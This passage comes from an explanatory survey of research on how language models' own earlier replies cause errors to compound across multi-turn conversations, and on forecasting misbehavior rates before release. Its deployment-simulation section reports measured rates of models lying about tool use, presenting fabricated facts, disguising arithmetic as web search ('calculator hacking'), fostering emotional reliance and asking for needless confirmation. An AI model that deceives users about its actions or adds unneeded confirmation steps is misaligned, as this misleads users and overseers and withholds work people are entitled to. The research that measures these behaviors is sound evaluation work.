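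They also repeated the test with newer models on Code, Database, Actions and Math, this time presenting the pieces in a logical order. Scores still fell sharply, so a confusing order cannot be the main cause. To narrow the gap, they added a mediator, a language model that reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The model that does the task receives only this request. The mediator follows rules that a language model derived from a few examples, each pairing a failed conversation with a complete version of the same instruction.

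| Model | Complete instruction | Pieces over several turns | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator raised scores by 20 to 24 points. For GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the average to only 54.7, and a memory tool that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5. The researchers conclude that models fail because they misread the user's intention, not because they forget facts.

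However, the mediator also removes the model's own replies from the input. The researchers' example rules require it to collect only details the user provided and to ignore the AI's responses. The improvement could come from removing the replies, from the clearer request, or from both, so it doesn't favor the intent-mismatch explanation over one based on the model's own earlier replies.

Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument also fits the middle of these conversations better than the end. They say that a vague message may lack the information needed to identify the user's intention. That is true after the first piece about Jay, but by the fifth the user has supplied everything needed, since models handle the same five pieces well when they come in one message.

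The two accounts overlap in the most plausible case, because a user's silence about a wrong guess can mislead the model only if the guess is still in the transcript. A user who rejected the guess might prevent the error, and so might removing the guess from the history. This also makes it hard to judge whether the simulations exaggerate the problem. Laban and colleagues think the simulations understate it, because the simulated user stays on topic and eventually reveals everything. But real users can object to an invented pastry or a wrong total, while the simulated user mostly continues with the next piece of the task.

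### Blanking every earlier reply

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li and colleagues measured the effect of the model's own replies by keeping the gradual disclosure and changing only the assistant's side of the conversation. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B on 627 instructions from the same six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.186 lower when the instructions were revealed over several turns than when they were given all at once. The gap ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

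They then took each finished conversation, left the user's messages unchanged, and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The same model wrote a new final reply to this edited history, and the researchers scored it. In the snowball problem, the model would still receive the five pieces one after another, but it would no longer see its answer of 3 hours.

Across 2,973 conversations, blanking raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.041. This average gives equal weight to every combination of model and task, and it hides large differences between them:

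| Conversations | Change in score after blanking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models and tasks | +0.027 | 0.013 to 0.041 |
| Actions, all models | +0.223 | 0.181 to 0.265 |
| Database, all models | +0.036 | −0.007 to 0.080 |
| Code, all models | −0.133 | −0.180 to −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 | −0.186 to −0.111 |

The results for Actions and Code probably differ because early replies are misleading in Actions and useful in Code. If the model writes a function call too early, it may invent values and then carry them into later calls. An early program can also rest on wrong assumptions, but it may be a sound draft that needs only a few changes. After blanking, the model has to write the whole program from the user's scattered requirements. This doesn't explain why DeepSeek V3.2 did so much worse without its own replies while the other four models improved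 on average.

In Li and colleagues' check on length, short and long fillers gave almost the same gain over 264 conversations (0.069 and 0.068). But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still have an effect as large as the gain of 0.027 in the full set. The gain in this sample was larger than in the full set, but chance could explain that, because the sample's interval of 0.024 to 0.115 includes 0.027.

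On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, blanking the model's replies changed the outcome in 26% of conversations but raised the success rate only from 69.1% to 74.7%, because the losses offset most of the gains. Of the 595 conversations that had originally failed, 303 (50.9%) succeeded after blanking. Of the 1,329 that had originally succeeded, 195 (14.7%) failed.

Some of these outcomes would probably have changed without any blanking, because the models' output varied somewhat between runs even at temperature 0. A conversation that failed once might succeed on a second attempt with the same history, or the reverse. This would inflate the numbers of rescued and spoiled conversations. The average gain is affected less, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out over the full set.

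### Replacing one reply at a time

Blanking all the model's earlier replies doesn't show which ones caused the failure, so Li and colleagues ran a second experiment, called Turn Surgery. They replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged", left everything before it unchanged, and replayed the user's remaining messages while the model wrote new replies. They repeated this for each reply before the final one, which gave about six edited versions per conversation.

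The researchers applied the method only to conversations in which the model had clearly done worse than with the complete instruction. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the model had to have succeeded with the complete instruction and failed in conversation. On the other two, its score had to be at least 0.10 lower in conversation. Of the 977 conversations that qualified, they chose 237, spread across models and tasks.

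In 151 of these conversations (63.7%), replacing at least one reply improved the final score. Of the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, 76 (48.4%) had at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% hurt.

A replacement's effect had almost no correlation with its distance from the user's last message (−0.005), so the harmful replies did not cluster near the end. In 100 of the 151 conversations, two or more replacements each helped on their own, so there was often no single reply where the conversation went wrong. A rule that deletes only old replies would therefore miss many of the harmful ones.

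The figures of 63.7% and 48.4% come from conversations that had already gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often a model's replies cause failures in general. On the right-or-wrong tasks, every selected conversation started with a score of 0, so a replacement could only raise the score or leave it unchanged. An unselected sample would also include successful conversations, where a replacement could lower the score.

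Each conversation also had several chances to improve. Suppose that replacing a reply had no effect, but that rerunning the model from that point succeeded 10% of the time. With six independent attempts, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%, which is almost the figure Li and colleagues found. They compared each edited version with the original outcome, not with a fresh run of the unedited conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how many reversals came from rerunning alone.

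To check whether the edited versions gave consistent results, they took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 cases, all three runs agreed on whether the replacement had helped, hurt or changed nothing. The results were fairly repeatable, but this check doesn't show how often the original conversations would have failed again.

### How much of the gap the model's replies explain

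The gain from blanking the model's replies is about 15% of the gap between complete instructions and conversations (0.027/0.186). The experiment doesn't show that the model's own replies cause 15% of the problem and gradual disclosure causes the rest.

Blanking the model's replies removes useful content along with harmful content, so the gain in score is the harm removed minus the benefit lost. If harmful replies lowered the average score by 0.10 and useful ones raised it by 0.073, blanking all of them would give the observed gain of 0.027. In that case, a method that removed only the harmful replies could recover more than half of the gap.

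The user's messages also stayed fixed, so some no longer fitted the history, as with the recorded questions in QuAC. If the model had asked how many snowballs Jay wanted, the user might have answered "60", which makes no sense once the model's question is replaced with "Acknowledged". The experiment therefore measures how the replies affect the model when the user's words don't change, but not how they affect what the user says.

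The average also depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which lost 0.149 when its replies were blanked. Every model has equal weight, so the other four gained about 0.071 on average. Their average gap was 0.180, so blanking closed about 40% of it. The 15% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much blanking helps any particular model. The 40% figure shouldn't replace it as the overall estimate, because it leaves out a model on the basis of its result.

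Finally, the two causes work together. Jay answered 3 hours only because the user mentioned the melting last, and that answer does harm only because it stays in the transcript. Giving all the facts at once would prevent the error, and so would deleting the early answer. Each cause could account for the entire failure, so their shares need not add up to 100%.

A similar experiment found a much larger effect. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, replayed conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on four of the tasks. They kept the user's messages and deleted all the earlier replies instead of replacing them. The last column gives the share of the gap that this closed, calculated from their results:

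| Task | Own replies | Replies deleted | Complete instruction | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 16.8% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 58% |
| Database | 38.2% | 43.2% | 61.2% | 22% |
| Math | 60.2% | 78.0% | 89.1% | 62% |
| Code | 74.4% | 79.9% | 84.8% | 53% |
| Average | 47.4% | 63.9% | 79.3% | 52% |

These shares are rough because the scores for complete instructions come from separate runs with a somewhat different scoring procedure. The gain on Code may be due to chance, since that test had only 164 problems, but the gains on Actions and Math are too large for that.

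Both experiments found the largest benefit on Actions, where early function calls often lack values that the user supplies later. They differ on Code, where Li and colleagues found a clear loss. The difference may come from the models tested or from the method. When the replies are deleted, the user's messages follow one another directly, much as they do when all the pieces arrive in one message. When each reply is replaced with "Acknowledged", the model still has to connect facts from separate exchanges, and its history contains a series of empty replies that it would have been unlikely to write.

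A model's own replies thus account for between a small part and more than half of the gap, depending on the model and task. Researchers created all of these conversations by splitting instructions so that each new piece could change the answer, but real users often send messages that make sense on their own. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing earlier replies from real chat logs.

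### Training models to wait for the details

If early guesses do much of the harm, a model that stopped making them should do better without any change to the user's messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to avoid early guesses. In the first stage, the models learned from example conversations in which the assistant put off answering, or asked for a missing detail, until it had everything it needed. In the second stage, each model held its own conversations, and training then moved its probabilities for the final answer toward those of the original model when given all the pieces in one message.

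After training, the models' scores on math problems in conversation rose from 39–61% to 60–82%. This closed 75% to 100% of the gap to the single-message version, although the smallest model became worse at single-message problems. Models can evidently learn to handle gradual disclosure fairly well. But the training changed both what the models wrote early on and how they used it later, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

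Llama-3.1-8B improved more when it was trained with its own earlier replies in the history than with stock ones. Before training, it solved 44.7% of the math problems in conversation, and after the first stage it solved 55.6%. The second stage raised its score to 60.0% when stock replies from a fixed collection replaced the model's earlier turns, and to 71.7% when the model wrote those turns itself. The higher score is about the same as its original score with all the pieces in one message (71.5%). The stock replies were sensible refusals to answer too soon, so the difference is hard to attribute to their quality. As with behavior cloning, training on histories the model would not have produced left it less prepared for its own.

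Zheng and colleagues trained the early replies more directly. Their model also wrote its own conversations, but training moved each early reply toward what the model would have written if its previous replies had been deleted. Another part of the training improved the final answer. Both parts together raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score in conversation from 52.8% to 66.1%. Without the training on early replies, the score reached 61.6%.

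## Real chat logs with the assistant's side removed

Huang and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier replies matter in ordinary conversations. They took logs of real chats between people and models, removed or shortened the assistant's side, and compared the replies models wrote next.

### Five versions of each conversation

The logs came from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, and ShareLM, which pools chats from several sources. The researchers drew 150 conversations from each, all 5 to 10 turns long and containing at least one word from a list of mathematical and programming terms. The list included everyday words such as "class" and "program", so the sample also included chats about policy and fiction. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller reasoning models: Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

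The models replied to the users' logged messages with different versions of the history in view:

- the full conversation
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder in place of each earlier reply
- all the user's messages, with each earlier reply cut to a one-sentence summary
- only the previous message and its reply
- nothing except the current message

GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one written from the full conversation. It chose the better one or called a tie, first for quality and then for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 60 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 54 and on topic in 55.

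A summary of the conversation, or its last exchange alone, often worked as well as the full text at about an eighth of the length. Omitting the assistant's replies altogether gave less consistent results, which depended on who had written the replies.

### Logged replies and the model's own

In the main comparison, the earlier replies came from the logs. The sampled WildChat conversations were with GPT-4 models, so Qwen3-4B, for example, continued from an other-model history written by GPT-4. Omitting the logged replies reduced quality somewhat.

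In an appendix, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with each model's own replies in the history. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B, omitting those replies now worked as well as keeping them, or slightly better. For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the judge still rated replies written from the full conversation higher on quality. A developer who had tested DeepSeek-R1 only on logged replies would have concluded that it benefits from a full transcript, even though it didn't when the replies were its own.

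There are two likely reasons why the logged replies were more useful. GPT-4 probably gave better answers than an 8-billion-parameter model, so its replies contained more to build on and fewer mistakes to copy. The user had also written the next message in response to those replies. A message such as "the second one is wrong" may make no sense if the tested model wrote a different list from the one in the log, or no list.

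QuAC's recorded questions had the same problem. The appendix experiment therefore probably understates how much a model needs its own replies.

The small models' histories also seem to have included their written reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that these long, noisy passages caused some of the harm. Chat software often drops that reasoning before the next turn, as it did for the Qwen3 models in the running-sum experiment. Qwen3-4B was also limited to 1,024 tokens per turn, including its reasoning, and the judge criticized some of its replies for stopping mid-sentence.

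The paper's conclusions changed along with its design. The first version, from February 2026, put each model's own replies in the history and suggested that users' messages alone were often enough to answer a follow-up. The version listed for ICLR 2026 repeated that suggestion and also suggested keeping only the previous turn. The latest abstract mentions only keeping the previous exchange, including the model's reply.

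The ratings also depended on whether the judge could read the assistant's earlier replies. In the first version, GPT-5 normally saw them along with the user's messages. When it saw only the user's messages, it rated replies written without the assistant's side as highly as those written with it, or higher, for all four models. The researchers suggest that reading the earlier replies may bias a judge toward an answer that continues them. But a judge that cannot see those replies cannot tell when a new answer contradicts them or ignores something the user wanted to keep. Either explanation could account for the change in ratings, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

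### How often mistakes carried over

A win rate shows the net effect of removing the replies. To estimate how often the replies did harm, Huang and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read conversations in which the tested models had responded with the full history in view. For each reply after the first, it judged whether something from an earlier reply had made that reply worse. They instructed it to ignore normal continuity, such as a correct reference to earlier work.

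It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations. Flags placed at random would have appeared in about 79 conversations, so these were clustered, averaging 1.8 per affected conversation. Compounding errors would produce this clustering, but so would a mix of easy and difficult conversations.

The flagger sorted the problems into five categories. These examples come from cases in which the reply written without the earlier ones scored much higher:

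| What carried over | Example |
|---|---|
| Code | A user asked for a plot using UMAP, a way of drawing complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for another method, t-SNE. GPT-5.2 kept a distance setting from the UMAP code, which the researchers count as a bug. |
| A formula | DeepSeek-R1 wrote a formula in which a higher "temperature" makes a model's output less varied. It then used the formula to explain temperature and got the effect backwards. |
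| A false statement | Qwen3-4B listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators. It listed them again in an abstract for a text that mentioned neither. |
| The previous task | A user told Qwen3-4B to reflect on its tutorial about Python functions. It wrote another tutorial. |
| A habit of reasoning | While planning a recipe program, Qwen3-4B noted about 30 items beginning with "Also". Two turns later, it noted more than 50. |

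A correction from the user did not always stop the carry-over. In one conversation about drawing a chart in an Android app, GPT-5.2 invented the import paths for a software library, which tell a program where to find the library's code. The user objected and pasted the correct function calls. GPT-5.2 agreed and changed the function names but kept the invented paths. When its earlier replies were omitted, it wrote the correct paths.

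In another of the logged conversations, GPT-4 repeatedly failed to fix a problem that the user kept reporting. The user had asked for a genetic algorithm, a program that improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations, and noticed that the population of 10 sometimes shrank to between 5 and 7. GPT-4's first fix reduced it to 2, the second raised it to 8, and the third brought it back to 2. The user then asked for a summary to paste into a new chat.

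This is the only example here in which a real user was responding to the model's own replies. However, there is no comparison run without the earlier conversation. GPT-4 never checked the function that produced the offspring in pairs, and it might have made the same mistake in a new conversation.

The 14.3% figure depends on how Claude Haiku 4.5 distinguished harm from ordinary continuity. It may have flagged errors that the model would have made anyway and missed errors it could not recognize. It looked only for harm, so the figure doesn't measure how often an earlier reply prevented a mistake.

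### The test with filler text

Huang and colleagues retested flagged cases after replacing the earlier text with filler of the same length. The carry-over disappeared in every retested case, so conversation length alone is unlikely to have caused it. This agrees with the earlier finding that short and long fillers had almost the same effect in the split-up tasks.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks that the earlier replies caused the errors. As in the Turn Surgery experiment, the researchers chose cases that had already gone wrong, so some of the mistakes would probably have disappeared in a rerun with nothing changed, through regression to the mean. This effect would rarely remove every mistake in a large set, but it could remove many.

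The definition of carry-over adds to the problem because filler contains no formula, code or false statement to copy. A new reply can therefore hardly meet the definition, even if it is wrong in some other way. A stronger test would rerun each flagged case with its original history as well as with filler, and score whether the new replies were correct. It would also include unflagged cases, since filler could make some of them worse.

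### Models that describe images

In a separate experiment, models made more errors when they could see the conversation so far. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. These models sometimes hallucinate, which here means describing things that are not in the picture. A second model, normally GPT-4o, played a user with a practical goal, such as finding a restroom in a restaurant. It had a list of the objects in the picture, their attributes and their relations, and it chose each question based on the conversation.

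Some of the questions had false premises. For example, the examiner asked what color the cat on the desk was when there was no cat, and one model replied that it was black.

Five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the questions under two conditions. In one, they saw the whole conversation so far, and in the other, they received each question on its own. The average effects of seeing the conversation were:

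| Measure | Change with the history |
|---|---|
| Hallucination score from a GPT-4-based grader, out of 100 | +11.7 |
| Share of the mentioned objects that are in the picture | −5.6 percentage points |
| Share of the picture's objects that the model mentions | −5.7 percentage points |
| Number of edits needed to turn the model's description into the true one, weighted by cost | +31.7 |

When the history was included, the models tended to repeat and elaborate on their earlier claims and mentioned fewer new objects. The last measure counts omitted objects as well as invented ones, so part of its increase comes from these omissions.

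Without the history, 21–25% of the objects the model mentioned were not in the picture, and this share changed little after the opening turns. With the history, the share started near 26%, rose to 30–32% in the first third of the conversation, and then stayed at about 30%.

The two-state model of a conversation predicts a rise followed by a plateau when recovery is fairly common. As a rough illustration, if we treat these percentages as shares of bad turns, with 23% for ε and 30% for the long-run share, the recovery rate r would be about 0.54. A bad turn would then double the chance that the next one is bad, from 23% to 46%, but the share of bad turns would still level off at 30%.

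Some of the increase in this experiment may have come from the examiner's earlier questions rather than the models' own replies. Asking each question on its own removes both, and some of the earlier questions had false premises. A model that sees an earlier question about a cat may mention the cat again even if its own reply was noncommittal. To separate the two effects, the researchers needed to keep the questions and remove only the answers, as Huang and colleagues did.

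The automatic graders are also imprecise. Across 50 pictures per model, the GPT-4-based grader's scores correlated with the number of hallucinations people found at only −0.02 to 0.33. A version of the edit measure that counts only invented content did somewhat better, at 0.22 to 0.33. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, since several measures show the same direction.

### Messages that refer back to a reply

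Removing a model's replies does little harm when the user's message makes sense without them. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of users' later messages as new, self-contained requests. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier turn, such as a request to use Python instead of Java. The remaining 33.1% referred to an earlier turn without concrete feedback, as in "And does George like it too?"

Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 were the models that did worse overall without their earlier replies, mainly because of messages that referred back to the conversation. On new requests, they did about as well without those replies as with the full conversation. On both kinds of follow-up, responses generated without the earlier replies won roughly 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

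Leaving out the assistant's earlier replies could still produce the winning response on follow-ups, because users often repeat or supply what the model needs. One user listed about 17 disks for a home storage server, asked for a plan, and later asked for a revision that put redundancy, storage space and replacement cost ahead of speed. A model could write a suitable plan from the list of disks and the new priorities without seeing its first plan. But the new plan might also change parts that the user had accepted, and a judge comparing two single replies may not penalize that enough.

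One-sentence summaries of the model's earlier replies keep a record of what it has done without most of the text it might copy. In one chat, a user asked for a function that divided testimonies in a table into segments, and the model's reply ran to 36,000 characters. Three turns later, the user asked for a different function that worked on a single piece of text. Given the full conversation, the model adapted its old code and never wrote the requested function, but it did write it when given summaries instead. In an early experiment with Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1, summaries worked better than the full conversation for both models, while on WildChat, omitting the replies helped DeepSeek-R1 and slightly hurt Qwen3-4B.

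Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep or omit the assistant's earlier replies. They trained it on GPT-5.2's results to predict which version the judge would prefer. With the classifier, the new replies were at least as good as those from the full conversation on 88% to 93% of turns, depending on the model, and the input was 38% to 49% shorter. The 88% to 93% figures count ties as successes and presumably include turns on which the classifier kept the full conversation, which changed nothing. The classifier's predictions were only moderately accurate, with an F1 of 0.61 out of 1.

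Removing the assistant's side of a conversation fails completely when that side holds information that exists nowhere else. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested models on tau2-bench, in which they use software tools to solve telecom customers' problems. The tool results appear only on the assistant's side, and when the researchers removed it, every model's success rate fell to 0%. This shows how much the models needed the tool results, which they had not written, but not how much they needed their own words.

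The same researchers tried to remove the assistant's mistakes while keeping its useful content. In their method, a second model infers what the user wants from the user's messages alone. It checks the assistant's earlier work against that description, and software can rebuild the history from the parts that pass. On WildChat conversations, a GPT-5-mini judge preferred the resulting replies to those written with the full history and to those written without the assistant's side, but this preference depended on which model was the judge. On tau2-bench, no version of the method beat the full history.

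The assistant's mistakes could also mislead the second model. When it could read the assistant's replies while working out what the user wanted, accuracy on two of three tasks with split-up instructions was lower than with no intervention. Telling it to rely only on the user's stated requirements did not close the gap, so the researchers withheld the replies from that step. A model that grades conversations may be misled in the same way, which would fit with GPT-5 changing its verdict when it could no longer read the earlier replies.

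## Predicting a new model's behaviour from an older model's conversations

Huang and colleagues compared replies written from different histories, but they had no record of how often their models misbehaved with real users. OpenAI has such records for its own models, and in 2026 it used them to check a test in which a new model continues real conversations that users had with an older one. The new model's replies are used to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. Many of the forecasts were close, which is the best evidence so far that a test can use another model's histories without losing much accuracy.

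### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called deployment simulation. Before model X is released, the researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with model Y, which is already in use. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have X write the next reply. A grading model then judges whether that reply falls into any of 20 categories of misbehavior, such as harassment or lying about the use of software tools. The share of replies in each category is the forecast for X. After X's release, the researchers grade its real conversations the same way and compare the two rates.

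With D_Y for the history distribution in conversations with Y, and e_X(h) for X's failure rate after history h in a given category, the forecast is an estimate of

r(X → Y) = Σ_h D_Y(h) × e_X(h)

The rate in use is defined with D_X in place of D_Y. When X is tested on Y's conversations, X writes the reply being judged, but Y wrote all the earlier ones, and the users were responding to Y. *SAPD* (2026), a method for training agents on recorded interactions, has the same structure and explicitly makes no claim that the recorded histories cover those the trained model would produce itself.

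The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with GPT-5-series models that reason before answering. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before any of them looked at the real rates.

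### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues express an error as the larger of two rates divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 15 and a forecast of 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. That was also the median error over all the forecasts, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the method. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

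| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

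A reply counts as a fabricated fact if it presents something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise. Emotional reliance means encouraging a user's harmful dependence on the model. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst, too low by a factor of 21.

The researchers compared the simulation with a test OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the GPT-5.4 system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI warns that error rates on these challenging prompts don't represent average traffic. The rates can still indicate whether a new model will be better or worse than the last one. The prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate changed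 by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

This is a small sample, and three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored zero, so the test could not predict any change. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Both tests also use conversations with older models, so the difference between them shows the advantage of a representative sample of conversations but is little evidence about who should write the earlier replies.

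A much simpler forecast was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation did better than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. To score a forecast p when K of N real replies fell into the category, they used

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where lower is better. On this scale, errors in common categories cost the most, so a few of them decided the result. The simulation gained a great deal on lying about tools and lost slightly more on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, it would have come out ahead.

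The simulation was a better forecast than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference follows from how the categories were divided, since the old rate is necessarily a bad forecast wherever the rate changed a lot. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

### Separating the old histories from the rest of the simulation

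A forecast can be wrong because Y's conversations differ from X's, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. For example, a web search may return different pages when the researchers run it again. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues took conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and had GPT-5.4 write the last reply again. This gave them a third rate, r(5.4 → 5.4), which uses the right histories but still depends on the simulated conditions. The full error is then a product of two ratios:

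r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The numerator and denominator of the first ratio on the right use the same model, graders and software, and differ only in the source of the histories. Williams and colleagues call this ratio's distance from 1 the prefix error. It measures how replacing the histories in use with those in a test affects a failure rate. The second ratio has the same histories in its numerator and denominator, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces real conditions.

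The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. In the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, the borrowed histories therefore contributed a factor of at most 2.5, and the simulated conditions contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that differed from the production system, which they have since fixed.

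A factor of 2.5 is large enough to matter. In the invoice example, the failure rate in use was about 2.5 times the rate with corrected histories. But 2.5 is the largest prefix error among 20 categories, and some of it may be noise, because the forecast for extremism was only 1.3 per 100,000. That is two or three replies if the researchers used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2.

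The prefix error also includes changes that have nothing to do with the model's earlier replies. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March, so their topics and users may differ. For earlier models, the typical variation in a category's rate during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions complicate that comparison. The effect of the borrowed replies may therefore be smaller than the prefix error, or larger if a change in topics offset some of that effect.

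### How a small prefix error can hide compounding

The replayed histories from GPT-5.2 contain that model's mistakes, whereas the tests with reference histories supplied correct replies. If two successive models make similar mistakes about equally often, the older model's conversations will contain roughly the bad replies the newer one would have produced. The forecast can then be accurate even if each bad reply greatly increases the chance of another.

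The two-state model of a conversation makes this concrete. Suppose the new model gives a bad reply in 1% of cases after a good one, and after a bad reply it recovers with a probability of only 0.05. The chance of a bad reply at turn 20 depends on who wrote the first 19:

| Author of the first 19 replies | Chance that the new model's 20th reply is bad |
|---|---|
| The new model itself | 11.8% |
| An older model with the same error and recovery rates | 11.8% |
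| An older model that makes first mistakes twice as often | 21.1% |
| An older model that never makes this mistake | 1.0% |

In the second row, there is no prefix error, although compounding has raised the failure rate almost twelvefold. In the third, the error is a factor of 1.8. Prefix errors of this size would be expected from neighboring models whether or not their mistakes compound. This is a strength of the method for forecasting, because the older model's mistakes stand in for the new model's. It also means that OpenAI's result cannot show that tests are reliable when they put correct replies in the history.

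The last row is the dangerous case because the borrowed histories contain no examples of a new failure. The replay therefore measures how often the failure first appears, but not how often it then repeats. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of GPT-5.1's replies to GPT-5's conversations would have discovered it before release. The method can therefore reveal a new failure even when it would underestimate the rate. The researchers caution against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

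For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low in 8 of the 11 categories of disallowed content. Missing repetitions would produce this pattern, but so would a constant bias in the simulation, and Williams and colleagues think their simulation had one. Emotional reliance deserves more attention because dependence on a model can plausibly build up over many turns. GPT-5.4's real rate in this category was three times the forecast. The old histories could account for much of this gap, but the prefix error they cause is at most a factor of 2.5, so the simulated conditions must account for a factor of at least 1.2.

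Averaging over all traffic can hide compounding too. Suppose 2% of replies come late in long conversations, and the real failure rate there is ten times the forecast because errors have accumulated. If the forecast is the same for all replies and right everywhere else, the overall rate will be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 times the forecast. This would be one of the better forecasts in the study, but it would be far too low for people in the longest conversations. Williams and colleagues break down their errors by category. Breaking them down by turn number as well would show whether the prefix error grows as conversations get longer.

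Grading only the last reply would still give the right average rate per reply if the histories were right, because the sampled messages come from all points in the conversations. But the average doesn't show whether 20 bad replies came from 20 conversations or from one. This matters for emotional reliance, where one conversation with 20 bad replies may do more harm than 20 conversations with one bad reply each.

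The categories also leave out ordinary mistakes. A model that misreads a date and then relies on the wrong one hasn't lied, knowingly made anything up or produced disallowed content. So none of the 20 forecasts tests whether an older model's conversations would predict the failures in the invoice example, or the lost details and outdated values in the experiments with split-up instructions. OpenAI notes that the same method could measure any property of a model's replies, so a developer could add a category for ordinary mistakes.

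### Simulating more than one reply

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that letting the new model write several replies in a row, so that some of its history was its own, did not meaningfully improve their estimates. They report this in a single sentence, with no further detail in the appendices, and don't say how many turns they simulated, how they produced the user's messages or which categories they measured.

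The lack of improvement is some evidence against strong compounding in these categories, but there are other explanations. The simulated conditions can cause errors of a factor of 8 or more, so correcting a much smaller error in the histories may make no visible difference to the forecasts. A few new replies at the end of a long conversation also leave most of the older model's text in place.

Longer simulations need someone to play the user, and a simulated user's messages can drift too. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of simulated users for coding agents, first had each simulator write one user message at a time from a recorded conversation. But in a full replay, each of the simulator's messages builds on its own earlier ones, so the study added a test in which the simulator writes three in a row. If OpenAI's researchers used a simulated user, their longer simulations may have made the model's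 side of the history more realistic and the user's side less so, with little net effect on the forecasts.

OpenAI does simulate conversations of many turns in other tests. Before it released GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced tests in which a simulated user talks with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm.

### Old public conversations

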